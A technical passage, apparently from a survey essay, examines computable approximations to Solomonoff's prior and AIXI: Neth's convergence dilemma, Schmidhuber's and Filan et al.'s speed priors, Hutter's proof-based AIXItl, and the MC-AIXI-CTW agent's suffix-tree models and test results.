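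Any two versions of Solomonoff's prior meet the condition in both directions, because each is at least a positive constant times the other. (Neth first rescales them so that their probabilities sum to one.) But Sterkenburg notes that, for any two versions, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, although these sequences have probability zero. The theorem also doesn't cover the short run. After ten zeros, a prior based on an odd enough machine may predict a 1, because "ten zeros, then ones" has a shorter program on that machine than "zeros forever".

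A computable approximation gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence, which may differ from that of another approximation. If the first approximation gives positive probability to a sequence that the second rules out, absolute continuity fails and the theorem no longer guarantees agreement. Neth then uses a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If a prior p is not absolutely continuous with respect to a prior p′, then p gives positive probability to the two becoming completely opposed, meaning that their total variation distance approaches one as the shared evidence grows.

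Laplace's rule and its repaired version can illustrate this. After the data 0101010101, the repaired predictor favours the alternating pattern by 2,772 to 1 and gives the next 0 a probability of 0.9998, while Laplace's rule gives it 0.5. If the alternation continues forever, the two predictors' forecasts stay apart permanently. The repaired predictor gives endless alternation a probability of one half before any data arrive, and this probability approaches one as the pattern continues, while Laplace's rule always gives it probability zero.

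Neth concludes that defenders of Solomonoff's prior can get convergence regardless of which machine they use only by accepting priors that no agent can compute. With computable priors, the choices of machine and approximation method are both subjective, and data may never remove their influence.

### Replies to the dilemma

Sterkenburg observes that every computable predictor counts as an approximation to M, given a suitable universal machine and suitable limits on computation. This includes Laplace's rule, though one could object that nobody thinks of it as an approximation to M. A designer can define a machine on which the predictor is the only program that runs within those limits. To exclude such cases, the defender needs a standard for which machines are natural, but convergence was supposed to make that standard unnecessary.

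A defender could also accept only approximations that are absolutely continuous with respect to one another. Neth answers that these would all give probability zero to the same computable sequences, and that this is a substantive assumption about the world. That is a serious problem for someone who wants a prior free of such assumptions, but less so for an engineer willing to exclude, for instance, every sequence that takes more than exponential time to compute. The engineer still has to defend that exclusion on other grounds, because the universality of M does not justify it.

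A computable method cannot escape diagonalization by letting its computing budget grow with the data instead of using a single fixed approximation. If a program sets the budget, the whole arrangement is one computable predictor with its own diagonal sequence, and if no program sets it, the method is incomputable. Sterkenburg makes the same point against the idea that limit-computable predictions are within practical reach.

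Neth also considers the reply that the approximations are only tools for reporting an agent's probabilities, and that the real ones come from the ideal prior. He doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior, because it seems able to represent and act on only computable ones. This doubt has less force against an agent that treats M as the definition of its task, because that agent needs beliefs about the values of M, and those beliefs can be computable, just as a person can have a computable opinion about an unsolved problem in arithmetic. But the agent's actions still depend on these beliefs, and two agents with the same definition and different estimation methods could disagree for as long as they operate.

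Nielsen and Stewart's theorem guarantees only a positive probability of permanent disagreement. In the example, that probability was one half because the alternating pattern had half the weight. If the disputed sequences have a combined weight of $2^{-100}$, the predictor that gives them this weight assigns agreement a probability of almost one. Neth's argument therefore refutes the claim that convergence is guaranteed, but it doesn't show that two sensible approximations will usually fail to converge.

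The dilemma changes when the prior defines a goal, because the data are then a fixed, finite record, such as the woman's answers, and only the amount of computation grows. Any two methods of approximation that converge to M on that record agree in the limit, but the choice of machine still affects the result because no further data arrive to correct it. A designer who defines a goal this way therefore can't use the convergence theorem to justify the choice of machine, even with unlimited computing power.

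### Priors that charge for running time

Legg's result about time limits suggests choosing which patterns to give up by giving less weight to slow programs. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objects that M assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposes a computable prior that doesn't. This prior is based on a principle from *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that the total prior probability of everything that cannot be computed within time t should be inversely proportional to t.

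The definition uses an algorithm called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of length up to i for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. A program one bit longer therefore gets half as many steps, and each phase costs about twice as much as the one before. The speed prior halves the weight of each successive phase to match:

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\,\to_i\,x}2^{-|p|}$$

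The inner sum covers the programs that print x in phase i. Suppose that program p needs t steps to print x. It first succeeds in about phase $|p|+\log_2 t$, and the weight of that phase is about $2^{-|p|}/t$. The formula then multiplies by $2^{-|p|}$ again, so the program contributes about $2^{-2|p|}/t$ and pays for its length twice. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove this equivalence up to a constant factor and propose a variant that charges for length only once:

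$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,\to\,x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps the program $p$ takes to print $x$. Kt is a measure of complexity that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so doubling the running time increases Kt as much as adding one bit to the program.

Both priors learn a useful range of patterns. Suppose a program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in $n^3$ steps. After a million symbols, its penalty under $S_{Kt}$ is its length plus about 60 bits for time. The total logarithmic loss can't exceed that sum, so the average loss per symbol becomes tiny. In general, Filan and colleagues show that either prior makes at most on the order of log n errors on a sequence that some program computes in time bounded by a fixed power of n (polynomial time).

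They also cover random data, under the condition that a program can estimate the true distribution μ in polynomial time to within a constant factor. Let $L_n^{S}$ and $L_n^{\mu}$ be the expected losses over n steps, with at most 1 lost per step, of a predictor based on $S_{Kt}$ and of one that knows μ. Then

$$L_n^{S}-L_n^{\mu}\;\le\;2D_n+2\sqrt{L_n^{\mu}D_n},\qquad D_n=O(\log n)$$

The extra loss is at most of order $\sqrt{n\log n}$, so the extra loss per step goes to zero. The same proof gives no useful bound for $S_{\text{Fast}}$. A program that prints 1,000 coin flips must contain roughly all 1,000 bits, and $S_{\text{Fast}}$ penalizes the program's length twice. It may therefore assign the data a probability of only about $2^{-2000}$ when the true probability is $2^{-1000}$. Filan and colleagues suspect that no comparable bound holds for Schmidhuber's prior on random data, but leave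 the question open.

| | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ (Schmidhuber) | $S_{Kt}$ (Filan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program of length l and running time t | about $2^{-2l}/t$ | $2^{-l}/t$ |
| Errors on polynomial-time sequences | order log n | order log n |
| Extra loss on random data | no useful bound known | order $\sqrt{n\log n}$ |
| Time to compute, for any string | exponential | doubly exponential |
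| Time to compute along a polynomial-time sequence | polynomial | exponential |

The computation times are upper bounds for approximating the true value to within any chosen percentage. A diagonal argument rules out a polynomial-time approximation of either prior on all strings. If one existed, a program could use it to build, in polynomial time, a sequence that it predicts wrongly at every step, but the approximation would have to learn that sequence with only about log n errors. Filan and colleagues write more generally that the speed priors and M all succeed on sequences in a certain class, "and therefore none are in that class".

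An older method by Vladimir Vovk runs in polynomial time, but the designer must fix a particular polynomial as the time limit in advance, and its guarantee does not cover distributions that need more time. $S_{Kt}$ covers every polynomial at once but is far slower to compute.

### What the charge does to the letters

In the letters example, $S_{Kt}$ gives program P, which prints "yes" to keeping the letters, a weight of $2^{-20}/10^9$, and program Q, which prints "no", a weight of $2^{-26}/10^3$. P gains a factor of 64 from being shorter but loses a factor of a million from being slower, so the odds now favour Q by 15,625 to 1. The chance of "yes" falls from 0.985 to about 0.00006. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ counts the difference in length twice. Under it, P finishes in phase 50 and Q in phase 36, and the odds in favour of Q are 256 to 1.

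Counting only finished programs also favoured Q, but that error disappeared at $10^9$ steps. With a speed prior, more computing confirms the answer, and with $S_{\text{Fast}}$ the agent can even become certain of it. After k phases, all later phases together can add at most $2^{-k}$. By the end of phase 62, which takes about $6\times10^{20}$ steps in total, this is too little for any unfinished program to reverse the answer. No finite computation could give such certainty about M. However, the agent is certain only about what the speed prior implies, and the speed prior gives the opposite answer to M.

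The corresponding guarantee for $S_{Kt}$ is useless in practice. Very long programs that run quickly still carry some weight, and Filan and colleagues can bound what remains after k phases only by 2/(k+1). Settling the question of the letters with that bound would take about 134 billion phases, and the number of steps would have some 40 billion digits. Even $S_{\text{Fast}}$ takes too much computation for most purposes. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) replaces it with a finite version that uses programs of fixed length, and says that this version is not guaranteed to converge to the full speed prior.

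More evidence of the same kind can make the problem worse. Suppose P takes $n^2$ steps to print n symbols, Q takes only n, and both match the whole record. When the record grows from 1,000 symbols to 10,000, the odds under $S_{Kt}$ shift towards Q by another factor of ten, while the odds under M stay at 64 to 1 for P. Filan and colleagues prove more generally that, as the data grow, programs lose all influence relative to a fast program that fits if they are slower than it by an ever-increasing factor.

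Evidence on which the two programs disagree has the opposite effect. Suppose the woman's real answers contradict Q, and each correction to Q adds 10 bits to its length. One correction reduces the odds in Q's favour from 15,625 to 1 to about 15 to 1. A second shifts them to about 67 to 1 in favour of P. A speed prior can therefore penalise computation time so heavily and still have good loss bounds, because a fast program that keeps making mistakes soon becomes too long. But the bounds limit mistakes only on questions whose answers later appear in the data, so Q never needs the correction if nobody asks her about the letters.

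### The defence that the world is cheap to compute

All of this counts against speed priors only if M is the right prior. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber's defence of speed priors starts from the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse's thesis that the universe is literally being computed, for example on a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that follow simple local rules. A very short program could compute every possible universe by running all programs in the way FAST does. It would produce our history as quickly as the fastest program for it, apart from a constant factor that may be huge. If worlds arise in this way, and those that take longer to compute are correspondingly rarer, then our history is a sample from the speed prior or from a prior that penalises time even more. The penalty for running time would then be a fact about the world, and M would be wrong because it ignores running time. A version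 of this argument on Serious Science adds that there is no physical evidence against a computable universe.

The defence has consequences that physicists could look for. If the history of the universe takes little computation, quantum events that seem random must come from a fast pseudorandom generator. *The New AI* suggests re-examining data from experiments on entangled particles for signs of one. Finding such a pattern would strongly support the defence, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence against it, because a good generator's pattern can go undetected by any particular test.

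Even if Zuse was right, the case for a speed prior is weaker for a short extract from history. The thesis is that the program behind the whole universe is fast for what it produces. The woman's answers are a tiny part of that output, and they came from a brain that the program had to compute along with everything else. Q reproduces the answers quickly by leaving all of that out. Schmidhuber's assumption about complete histories gives no particular reason to expect such a shortcut to predict her next answer. M has a related weakness, since it also favors shortcuts if they are short enough, but in this example the penalty on computing time puts the shortcut ahead.

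One can also defend the charge for time without any claim about physics. Legg remarks that we wouldn't usually call a very short algorithm simple if it took an enormous amount of time to run. Someone who agrees might have wanted a speed prior all along, and for that person the definition requires burning the letters. Other reasons for the charge include the hope of keeping out programs that would manipulate the predictions. But for a designer who wanted the answer M gives and chose a speed prior only because M is incomputable, the preference for Q is an artefact that more computing power will not remove.

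## AIXItl: selecting programs by what can be proved about them

Hutter's time-bounded agent, AIXItl, keeps the incomputable mixture ξ, unlike an agent with a speed prior. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps per cycle of action and percept, and it follows the one with the highest proven guarantee of expected reward under ξ. The index k numbers the cycles. Hutter presented the construction in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and revised it in the 2003 text that also defines AIXI.

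### The simpler design that Hutter set aside

The most direct way to bound AIXI is to shorten the sum in ξ so that it covers only environment models of at most l bits that run within t steps:

$$\xi^{tl}=\sum_{\rho\,:\,|\rho|\le l,\ t(\rho)\le t}2^{-|\rho|}\,\rho$$

Each ρ is a program that gives probabilities for the next percept. The agent then plans as AIXI does, with $\xi^{tl}$ in place of ξ. Each cycle takes on the order of $2^l\cdot t$ steps for each possible future. With l = 20, t = $10^6$ and the $8^{20}$ futures of the earlier example, one action takes about $10^{30}$ steps.

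Hutter objects that this agent is guaranteed to beat only agents that know a particular environment within the limits and plan in it by brute force. In chess, such an agent searches every line of play to a fixed depth, and it plays very badly if it must move in reasonable time. Good chess programs take shortcuts, but a mixture of environment models contains no shortcuts for choosing moves. The mixture works better for pure prediction, where choosing an output takes hardly longer than computing the probabilities.

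Hutter therefore applies the limits to whole agents. A candidate may be any program that reads the history and outputs an action, by any method, and it may store information from one cycle to the next. The computation time then no longer depends on the number of possible futures, because a candidate that looks ahead must do so within its own t steps. In each cycle, the algorithm selects a single candidate instead of averaging over them, which Hutter calls a "best vote", so it needs a way to compare them.

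### Claims and the value that limits them

Each candidate p must print a number w along with its action. The number is a claim about the reward that p would collect from now on if it stayed in control. Hutter measures that reward by

$$V^{p}_{\xi}(h)=\sum_{q\ \text{consistent with}\ h}2^{-|q|}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)$$

Here h is the history so far, and the bracket is the total reward that the environment program q returns up to cycle m when p chooses the actions. The sum includes programs q of any length and running time, so it uses the full mixture.

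A candidate is a "valid approximation", written VA(p), if its claim never exceeds this value:

$$\text{VA}(p):\quad w^{p}(h)\le V^{p}_{\xi}(h)\ \text{ in every cycle and for every history } h$$

The condition covers every possible history, including those that never occur, so a program fails if it claims more expected reward than it would get in even one of them. If rewards are never negative, a program that always claims zero passes.

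Hutter doesn't normalise the value by dividing the sum by the total weight of the programs consistent with h. That total is the same for every candidate, so dividing by it wouldn't change their order, and leaving it out makes the proofs possible. Exhibiting some programs q and the rewards they give is enough to prove a lower bound on the sum. A lower bound on the ratio would also require an upper bound on the total weight, which is as hard to get as an upper bound on M.

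The letters example shows the difference. Treat the woman's record as the history, and let the reward be 1 if the action matches the answer that the environment program would give. Keeping the letters has an undivided value of $2^{-20}$, from program P, and burning them has $2^{-26}$, from program Q. The normalised value of keeping them is 0.985. But as long as the 10-bit program that never settles might reproduce the record, the best lower bound on that value is about $2^{-20}/2^{-10}$, or 0.001. Proving that this program never prints the record would raise the bound, but no sound proof system can decide all such cases.

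An undivided claim is hard to interpret as a forecast. It shrinks as the growing history rules out more programs, so even an excellent plan may have a claim of one in a million. The claim is useful only for comparison with others in the same cycle.

### The algorithm and its theorem

AIXItl first does a large amount of preparation:

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits, check whether it is a proof of VA(p) for some program p in a fixed formal system, and keep each p for which it is.
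2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. Modify the rest so that a program that has not answered after t steps in a cycle is stopped, with a claim of zero and an arbitrary action.

In each cycle, AIXItl runs all the remaining programs on the history, finds the one with the highest claim, performs that program's action, and reads the next percept. The programs resume in the next cycle from where they stopped.

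The theorem uses an order on programs in which p is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p′ if p's claim is at least as high as that of p′ in every cycle and after every history. Hutter states that AIXItl is effectively more or equally intelligent than every program p that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of VA(p) no longer than $l_P$. This holds because such a p passes the first two steps of the preparation, the third leaves it unchanged, and AIXItl takes the highest claim of all.

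The algorithm itself is tiny, since its length grows only with the logarithm of $l\cdot t\cdot l_P$. Running it is another matter:

| Limits | Cost formula | Steps | Time at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| l = 20, t = $10^6$ | $2^l\cdot t$ per cycle | about $10^{12}$ | 17 minutes |
| l = 40, t = $10^6$ | $2^l\cdot t$ per cycle | about $10^{18}$ | 35 years |
| $l_P$ = 100 | $l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P}$, once | about $10^{34}$ | $4\times10^{17}$ years |

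The formulas leave out constant factors. A proof of 100 bits is about a dozen characters of text, far too short to state VA(p) for any interesting program. The preparation therefore takes most of the computation time in any realistic lifetime of the agent, as Hutter acknowledges. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000), Hutter doesn't rule out a direct implementation for toy problems, because other search methods with the same factor of $2^l$ have worked on some tasks. This argument concerns the computation time per cycle and doesn't address the proof search. Hutter also concedes that the construction seems to have moved the AI problem "just to a different level".

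### A short proof about a slow program

P needs $10^9$ steps to finish, so the agents that count only finished programs never get P's answer if they run each program for $10^6$ steps. AIXItl doesn't need to run P if it has a proof about P.

For example, suppose P spends nearly all its time adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 400 million, one by one, and prints "yes" if the total is even. The formula for such sums gives 200,000,000 × 400,000,001, which is even, and the formula can be proved in a few lines. A candidate K runs Q for a thousand steps to reproduce the woman's record. If the history matches, K prints "keep" with a claim of $2^{-20}$, and otherwise it prints a claim of zero. Proving VA(K) then only requires proving that P prints this record followed by "yes". If that proof fits into $l_P$ bits and K fits into l bits, K takes part in the vote. A rival that burns the letters can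 prove a claim of at most $2^{-26}$, which is 64 times smaller than K's, so K wins and the letters survive.

Hutter describes this possibility himself. Short, slow programs contribute most of the value, and a proof can establish a high lower bound "without explicitly executing" them. His example is the digits of π, which a short program may compute slowly and a longer one quickly. Anyone who can prove the two equivalent can run the fast program and treat the result as the short program's output.

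He gives encryption as an extreme example. AIXI can easily break a code based on the product of two large primes, because the rule is simple and AIXI's definition ignores computing time. AIXItl could in theory find the primes once and for all during its preparation, but no practical amount of preparation would be enough. A candidate program with the right primes written into it could decrypt quickly, and one multiplication would check them.

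A faithful simulation of someone's deliberation probably has no formula like the one for sums. The only proof of P's answer might then be a transcript of its billion steps, and with any ordinary $l_P$ the agent would burn the letters after all. Raising t above $10^9$ would solve the problem, as it did for simple counting. A candidate can then run P and other short programs, and claim only the weight of what they have printed. Its claims are valid by construction, and Hutter notes that such a check within each cycle makes VA(p) easy to prove.

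Even when AIXItl burns the letters, its claims are true of the ideal definition. The counting agent computes the chance of "yes" as zero, which is false of M. AIXItl has proved that burning is worth at least $2^{-26}$ and that keeping is worth at least zero. The proof limit restricts only what AIXItl can prove about its goal, so a longer limit or a clever lemma from a mathematician could overturn the decision without changing the goal.

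AIXItl uses a cruder rule to act on that evidence. It treats a value without a proof as if it were zero, and it cannot record that an unproved claim is probably true, whereas an agent with probabilistic beliefs about an uncomputed goal could. It also cannot give up a little reward for a longer proof search, because the designer fixes $l_P$ before the first cycle. In operation, it maximises claimed value among claims with short enough proofs. This is a computable surrogate with a known relation to the ideal value.

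### When the best policy has no short proof

A one-sided guarantee can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose the agent can either play a game against an opponent, with a reward of 1 for a win, or decline and take a fixed payment of 0.4. Policy A plays very well, but nobody can explain briefly why it wins. Policy B uses a simple strategy that is easier to analyse, and policy C takes the payment. For each policy, many candidate programs act alike but print different claims, and the table gives the highest claim that can be proved within the limit. The numbers are invented, and dividing them by the common total weight lets us read them as expected rewards.

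| Policy | True value under ξ | Short proofs | Longer proofs | Very long proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong player | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| B, simple player | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| C, fixed payment | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| AIXItl follows | | C | B | A |

With short proofs the order is exactly reversed, and AIXItl loses 0.5 of expected reward. A version of A that prints 0.90 is a valid approximation, but the first step of the preparation never finds it. The theorem still holds, because it compares AIXItl's claim of 0.39 with A's provable claim of 0.05. "Effectively more intelligent" refers to these claims, so AIXItl counts as more intelligent than A even though A would earn more than twice as much.

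The outcome also depends on the formal system. If the designer adds a true theorem about the game as an axiom, the proof about B may become short enough to count, in which case AIXItl plays instead of taking the payment. This dependence is an artefact of the approximation, because nothing in the definition of the task, including ξ and the woman's record, determines which axioms to use. A false axiom could do more damage if it makes the system inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves VA(p) for every p, including a program that always prints the highest possible claim and acts at random, although the proof still has to fit within $l_P$.

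The main weakness, which Hutter lists among his open questions, is that a program may produce good actions quickly but take far too long to justify them. He doubts that sophisticated programs can produce good actions without any justification, though he admits that the justification may not translate into an estimate of $V^{p}_{\xi}$. The admission is more important than the doubt, because a program that emerged from a million practice games may have excellent evidence in its past results but no proof about a weighted sum over all environment programs.

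For the same reason, Hutter's summary that AIXItl is a solution to AI if any computable solution exists needs care. The theorem supports this only if the existing solution also prints high claims, with a proof of their validity that fits within the limit. The web page for his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* is even less precise. It calls AIXItl "superior to any other time t and space l bounded agent" without mentioning proofs.

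One could instead judge programs by what they achieve. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines the best design as a program that behaves at least as well on a given machine as any other program the machine can run. A theorem about such a design is about its actual behaviour, so policy A would win the comparison above. But someone has to prove the theorem for the whole class of programs. The paper does so only for very simple agents and states that the strict version is likely to be difficult for larger classes.

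More resources do eventually correct the ranking. Hutter's December 2000 paper says that AIXItl converges to AIXI's behaviour as t and l grow. The 2003 text says only that this is expected "in some sense", and adds that $l_P$ must grow too, which is necessary because a fixed $l_P$ allows only finitely many proofs. As t, l and $l_P$ all grow, the highest provable claim for any given history gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable value. The winning program's true value is at least as high as its claim, so its action is nearly optimal. As with the limits in Leike and Hutter's results, there is no indication of how far away this limit is. A designer knows that the winning program is worth at least its claim, but has no upper bound on what a discarded program would have been worth.

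### Changing programs in the middle of a plan

Each claim rests on the assumption that the program printing it will stay in control. AIXItl doesn't guarantee this, because it selects a program again in every cycle.

Suppose that program A starts a plan that yields no reward now and a reward of 0.6 in the next cycle if A completes it. A's claim of 0.6 is correct and wins the vote. In the next cycle A still prints the right action, but it can't justify that action within t steps and prints a claim of zero. Program B prints a claim of 0.1 for a different action, so AIXItl follows B and receives 0.1. Both programs are valid approximations, but AIXItl as a whole is not, because it printed 0.6 for a course of action that it then abandoned. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover the validity of AIXItl's own claims.

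Programs that are quick at first and slow later cause a similar problem. The proof applies to the original program, but the preparation cuts that program off after t steps. AIXItl may therefore start a plan that the program needs more time to complete.

Hutter comes close to this point when he notes that programs must be able to continue strategies that others have started. He compares this to taking over another player's chess game, which is usually hard in the middle of a game and easy between games, and he expects little trouble in environments that consist of separate episodes. A stricter validity condition would also help. It could require that a program's current claim never exceed the ξ-weighted sum, over possible percepts, of the reward in this cycle and the program's own next claim. For a life of fixed length, one can then show by working backwards from the last cycle that AIXItl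 obtains at least what it claims, because it abandons a program only for one with a higher claim. In the example, A could no longer claim 0.6 at the start, but more good programs would have to print low claims.

### The agent that often goes by the same name

Short descriptions of AIXItl tend to leave out the proofs. *AIXI and universal intelligence*, an online introduction, mentions only the limits on running time and program length, the convergence to AIXI and the computation time of $2^l\cdot t$. A reader could easily mistake the agent it describes for AIXI with the shortened mixture $\xi^{tl}$. The 2000 text makes this mistake more likely by using one symbol for both agents.

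| | AIXI with the shortened mixture | AIXItl |
|---|---|---|
| The limits apply to | models of the environment | whole agents |
| It maximises | expected reward under $\xi^{tl}$ | the highest provable claim about value under ξ |
| An environment program that is too slow to run | has no weight | can count through a proof |
| Cost per cycle | $2^l\cdot t$ times the number of futures | $2^l\cdot t$ |
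| Preparation | no proof search | $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ |
| Guarantee | relative to brute-force planners for environments within the limits | claims at least as high as those of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof |

The statement that AIXItl "ignores slow environments" is therefore true only of the first agent. It is also a mistake to credit that agent with the theorem about claims. Both agents approach AIXI as their limits grow, so convergence alone doesn't distinguish them.

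What the two agents maximise differs less than the table suggests. If the shortened mixture only omits some of the programs in ξ, and rewards are never negative, the undivided value it gives a policy is a valid lower bound on the policy's value under ξ. Given enough steps, a candidate program could compute that number and submit it as its claim in AIXItl's vote. The first agent treats the number as the value of its plan, and only a larger t or l could count against it. AIXItl would drop the same plan as soon as another program had a higher claim with a proof, even if the proof concerned an environment that neither agent had time to run.

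## MC-AIXI-CTW: sampled planning over a small class of models

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes a version of the design that Hutter had set aside, AIXI with a shortened mixture, that runs on an ordinary workstation. It replaces programs with a much smaller family of models that a computer can average over exactly, and the full tree of possible futures with a random sample. The resulting agent, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, learned several simple games without being given the rules.

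### Suffix trees in place of programs

The agent stores its history as a string of bits and predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. A prediction suffix tree is a rule for how far back to look. For example, a tree with three leaves might sort histories as follows:

- Leaf A: the last bit is 1.
- Leaf B: the last bit is 0 and the one before it is 1.
- Leaf C: the last two bits are both 0.

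Each leaf counts the zeros and ones that have followed its context. If it has counted a zeros and b ones, it gives the next bit a probability of

$$\Pr(\text{next bit is }1)=\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

This formula is called the KT estimator, after Krichevsky and Trofimov. A leaf with no data gives a 1 a probability of 0.5, and a leaf that has counted three 0s and one 1 gives it 1.5/5, or 0.3. If leaf B has those counts and the history ends in 1110, the tree also gives a 1 a probability of 0.3.

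The prior favours small trees. A tree's code lists its nodes, starting from the root, with a 1 for each node that branches and a 0 for each leaf. Leaves at the maximum depth D need no symbol because they cannot branch. The tree's weight is one half to the power of the number of symbols in its code. With D = 3, the tree above has the code 10100 and a weight of 1/32, while a tree that ignores the past has the code 0 and a weight of 1/2. The weights of all trees up to depth D add up to one.

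There are about $2\times10^{45}$ such trees for D = 8, so nobody could average them one by one. Context-tree weighting (CTW), an algorithm from data compression, gets the exact average from a single tree of depth D:

$$P_w(n)=\tfrac12\,P_{KT}(n)+\tfrac12\,P_w(n0)\,P_w(n1)$$

Here n is a context, and n0 and n1 are the same context extended one bit further into the past. $P_{KT}(n)$ is the probability that the estimator assigns to all the bits that have followed n. The formula gives half the weight to stopping at n and half to looking one bit further back. The recursion stops at depth D, where $P_w$ equals $P_{KT}$. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root, so with D = 8 an update changes nine nodes.

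For an agent, the bits that encode actions enter the context, but the model doesn't predict them. Veness and colleagues also use a separate tree for each bit of a percept, so that the model can tell which part of the observation or reward it is predicting. Writing Υ for the resulting mixture, and leaving out the details of the encoding, we can compare it with the ideal one:

$$\xi=\sum_{\rho}2^{-K(\rho)}\rho\qquad\qquad \Upsilon=\sum_{T}2^{-\Gamma(T)}\Pr\nolimits_T$$

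K(ρ) is the length of the shortest program for the environment ρ, and Γ(T) is the length of the code for the tree T. Veness and colleagues point out that both priors favour simpler models, and they regard the smaller model class as the main difference. But the exponents also measure different things, so a pattern with a very short program can require an enormous tree.

### Planning by sampling

An exact plan would require the agent to consider every combination of actions and percepts up to its horizon, m steps ahead. Its planner, called ρUCT, instead plays out imagined futures one at a time:

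1. Starting from the present, choose an action by the rule below and draw a percept at random from the model. Repeat this until the imagined history is one that the planner hasn't stored yet.
2. Store it, then choose random actions until the horizon.
3. Add up the rewards, and update the average at every stored history along the way.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. During the search, the planner picks the action a with the highest value of

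$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}}$$

The first term is the average reward so far after taking a at history h, divided by the largest possible range of total reward, where α and β are the smallest and largest rewards. The second term is a bonus for actions that the planner has rarely tried. N counts visits, and C sets the size of the bonus. Suppose C = 1. An action with a scaled average of 0.6 after 90 tries totals 0.83, and another with 0.4 after 10 tries totals 1.08, so the planner tries the second action next. As visits accumulate, the bonuses shrink and most simulations go to the better action.

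The model keeps learning inside each simulated future, so the planner can in principle find that gathering information increases later reward. But the experiments used horizons of only 2 to 12 steps, too short for most such benefits to appear, and Veness and colleagues also had to make the agent take random actions.

The planner's estimates converge. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, a shorter conference paper on the same agent, state the result for any error ε > 0 and any history h:

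$$\lim_{N(h)\to\infty}\Pr\left(\left|V^m_\rho(h)-\hat V^m_\rho(h)\right|\le\varepsilon\right)=1$$

Here ρ is whatever model the planner draws its percepts from. The journal version replaces ρ with the true environment, which is correct only if the planner's model is the true environment. MC-AIXI-CTW draws its percepts from Υ, so more simulations bring it closer to the best m-step plan for a world that behaves as Υ predicts.

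### What the agent learned to do

The journal paper describes nine test domains. In the simplest, the agent moves along a corridor of four cells that all look the same. In Tiger, it must choose between a door with gold behind it and a door with a tiger behind it. It can first listen for the tiger, which reduces its reward but gives the right answer 85 percent of the time. Extended Tiger adds a chair: the agent can listen usefully only while seated and has to stand before opening a door.

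The table shows how much experience and how many simulations per decision the agent needed for near-optimal play in eight of the domains, along with its average reward per cycle. The last column gives results with ρUCT replaced by a simpler planner that averages over random futures after each possible first action.

| Domain | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Reward with ρUCT | Reward with simpler planner |
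|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

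Two of these scores are easy to check. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible average in the agent's position is 1/18, or about 0.056. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best response is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper once and return to scissors. A third of the scissors rounds end in that loss, so one round in four brings a certain reward of 1 and the rest average zero. The overall average is therefore 0.25, which the agent reached.

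Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other programs that learn from histories. U-Tree divides histories into states using statistical tests, and Active-LZ builds its contexts the way a file compressor does. MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as both in every comparison. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and couldn't attempt tic-tac-toe, because it would have had to list every possible percept at each step. The comparison with U-Tree is less reliable, because no public version existed and Veness and colleagues had to make many design choices themselves.

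The ninth domain is a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only nearby walls, food and ghosts in its line of sight, and a few other signals. The game has about $10^{60}$ states, and nobody knows the best possible score. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with nothing in view. Each cycle takes 26 bits, so the 96-bit context covers fewer than four moves. The short context may explain the erratic movement, though Veness and colleagues don't say so.

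The simpler planner did nearly as well in most domains. The exception is Extended Tiger, where it scored about what an agent would earn by only listening. Veness and colleagues conclude that, in these tests, planning several steps ahead matters less than learning an accurate model.

### Planning error and model-class error

An agent that knows its model perfectly can still choose badly if it samples too few futures. This is a planning error, and more simulations remove it. If no model in the class fits the world, the agent has a model-class error, which more simulations cannot reduce.

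For example, suppose that history comes in blocks of 13 bits. Each block consists of a random bit, ten zeros, a one, and an answer that copies the random bit. A short program captures the rule, so a predictor based on M soon gets every answer right. With D = 8, the agent's context just before the answer is always 00000001. The random bit is 12 bits before the answer, so no tree in the class can use it to predict the answer. About half the answers are ones, so the predicted chance of a one settles at one half, however many blocks the agent sees.

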